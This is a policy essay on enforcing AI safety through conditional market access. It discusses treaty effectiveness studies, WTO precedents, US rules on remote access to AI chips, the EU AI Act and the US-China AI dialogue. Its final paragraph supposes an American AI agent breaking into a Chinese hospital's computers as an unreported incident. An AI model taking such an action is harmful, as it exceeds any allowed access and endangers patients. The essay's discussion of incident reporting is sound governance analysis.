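In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tested whether treaties achieved their own aims. Governments have signed more than 250,000 treaties, but few researchers have measured their effects. Over ten years, the team searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records, as Hoffman explains in an article for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's effects and combined the results of the 82 higher-quality ones.

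Only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their intended effects. Other kinds, including treaties on the environment, human rights, security and maritime matters, did not, which is a reason for caution about the shipping precedent. Of the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms had the potential to make these other treaties more effective.

Trager and colleagues cite the study as evidence that agreements enforced through trade are the most likely to succeed, but it found that treaties *about* trade work, which is a narrower result. Those treaties may work because exporters want their governments to keep them. An AI treaty would be about safety and would use trade restrictions as a punishment. The study's finding on enforcement supports the IAIO better, but countries may agree to strong enforcement mostly when they already intend to comply. If so, the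 treaties' success would be due to that intention rather than to the enforcement.

Hoffman and colleagues also found that successful treaties worked through social pressure and shared norms more than through slow legal processes. This fits the FATF, since much of the damage from its lists comes from how others view the listed countries. The finding suggests that a certificate might influence a government that cares about its reputation even before many countries have passed import bans.

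The Council of Europe adopted the first binding treaty on AI in May 2024. *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law* (da Fonseca Azevedo, 2024) reports that ten parties had signed it by that September, including the EU, Britain and the United States. The treaty mainly calls for governments to report on how they carry it out, and they lose no trade by ignoring it. Based on evidence from other fields, I don't expect it to change much by itself.

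### Whether trade law allows it

A country shut out of a market could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members promise not to discriminate unfairly against one another's products. Trager and colleagues think AI trade bans would probably be lawful. WTO rules let members restrict trade to protect life or health if the restriction isn't arbitrary or a disguised way of protecting local companies. Judges would weigh the importance of the aim, how much the ban helped achieve it, how much trade it stopped, and whether a milder measure would have worked as well.

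The United States has already defended a ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles could justify such a ban but ruled against the way the United States had applied it, because it had required other countries to adopt essentially the American programme and had negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then began to accept different programmes that worked about as well and offered talks to all of the countries, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban.

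An AI ban could follow the same course. It should accept any regulatory system that controls the danger about equally well, and every country should have a real chance to get a certificate. The IAIO's minimum standards would allow this, but a ban that required countries to copy the EU's AI Act would probably fail.

A chatbot that runs on a foreign server is probably a service, and the best precedent for services is a dispute over online gambling. Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws that kept out its gambling websites. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body agreed that the United States could restrict remote gambling to protect public morals. But the United States lost on one point because it could not show that the same restrictions applied to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. A country that banned uncertified foreign models while exempting its own developers would be open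 to the same objection.

Da Fonseca Azevedo discusses the unsettled question of whether AI falls under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers product rules such as safety requirements. Governments have already notified the committee that runs the agreement of some of their AI rules, so they seem to think it covers at least some AI. The question matters because the agreement favours rules that follow an international standard. The IAIO could supply one, but in a 2012 case about tuna the WTO's Appellate Body refused to count the standard of a body that countries could join only by invitation. If a few allies founded the IAIO, they would have to open it to every country to get this benefit.

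A government can also say that a ban protects its essential security interests. WTO panels have put limits on this exception, although its text covers any action that a country "considers necessary". In 2022 they rejected the American claim that tariffs on steel were a matter of national security. A ban on models that help to build weapons would be easier to defend than the tariffs were.

The legal answer may have little practical effect, because the WTO also depends on governments to appoint its judges and comply with its rulings. Its Appellate Body stopped hearing new cases in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of judges. Earlier, when the United States failed to change its gambling laws, the WTO allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but retaliation on that scale by a country of about 100,000 people was unlikely to change American law.

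### A border for software and computing power

A government can act at several points between a foreign developer and local users, even though customs officers can't inspect what people type into a foreign chatbot. It can forbid local companies to use uncertified models, which should work fairly well for banks and hospitals because inspectors already visit them. It can also order app stores to remove a product, or stop banks from handling payments to its developer, as the United States has done with illegal online gambling since 2006.

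A national government can order a developer to stop serving its country. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company cut off ChatGPT in Italy until late April, when it had made some of the changes the authority wanted. People could still reach the service by making their computers appear to be abroad. The order worked because OpenAI wanted to do business in Europe.

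A similar gap in export controls let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department previously advised that renting out computing power was outside its export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer.

The November rule meant to close the loophole requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies from China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That limit is equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed in the earlier examples,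 that many chips would take about 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

The rule also applies to chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre in another country later starts renting computing power to a Chinese company above the limit, its operator needs an American licence. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days from the start of the rule to get one. Chip exporters must keep records of how data centre operators check their customers, and if an operator won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping any chips.

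The treatment of Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil is an even closer parallel to the IAIO, because each country's access to advanced chips depends partly on an assessment of its government's regulation. Advanced chips going to these five countries now need a licence in most cases unless the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States. Officials deciding on an application will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement. The Vanguard USA adds that the department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with measures including import restrictions.

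This is a demanding version of conditional market access. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions on American technology. It isn't a safety measure, so a Chinese developer can't earn an exemption by having excellent safeguards. The rule exempts some systems that only recommend products or content, but otherwise applies regardless of what the customer is building. A safety regime could use the same customer checks and records with a different test for who gets access.

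WilmerHale doubts whether the department has the legal authority for all of this. The department had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it clearer powers over cloud computing, but Congress has not passed it. If a data centre operator challenged the rule in court and won, the United States would need a new law to close the gap again. Export bans also become less effective as other countries learn to make their own chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that China has ordered few of the H200 chips it may buy under licence as it tries to build its own. But he thinks China is probably many years behind.

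### Where the EU, the United States and China stand

The EU already sets conditions on access to its market, but under its AI Act it examines the company or product, not the company's home government. The Act covers foreign developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, and most must appoint a representative there. Its rules for high-risk uses will apply to a foreign system even if only its output is used in the EU. So a company in India that ranked job applicants for a German employer would have to use a system that met EU requirements.

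In data protection, by contrast, the EU certifies countries. If the European Commission decides that a country protects personal data about as well as the EU does, companies can send data there freely. The Commission has approved special arrangements with the United States three times, and the EU's highest court struck down the first two because American intelligence agencies had too much access to Europeans' data. The Commission negotiated a replacement each time because so much business depended on the data transfers. An IAIO would face similar pressure to keep certifying major trading partners, and would benefit from a court that could overturn its certifications.

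The United States has openly opposed a powerful international body. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the administration totally rejected centralised control of AI by international organisations. The November chip rule shows that the administration is willing to put conditions on other countries' access to American technology, but it wants to decide those conditions itself.

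China says it wants the UN to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, also proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation, based in Shanghai. China would have more influence in these bodies than in one founded by American allies, and it would have a veto in the Security Council. It opposes the American chip rule, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and its commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

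At a summit in Washington in late September 2026, the two governments nevertheless agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* says China expected the next round in November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides also expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). If they agreed on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, they would have a start on the minimum standards any certifying body needs.

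Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's report mentions no way to check whether either side complies. China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times reports that the meeting produced no major breakthrough. Neither report says whether the dialogue's November round had taken place. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

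Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the US-China dialogue to produce a system for reporting incidents rather than a comprehensive agreement on governing AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. China is close enough behind the United States to think it can catch up, so neither side wants to accept limits that might help the other.

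Even a warning system would depend on national law. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the US and Chinese governments would each first have to make their own large AI companies report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on which incidents to share. The United States has no general federal law requiring such reports. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the White House could warn Beijing only if the developer noticed and chose to report it, or if someone else found out.
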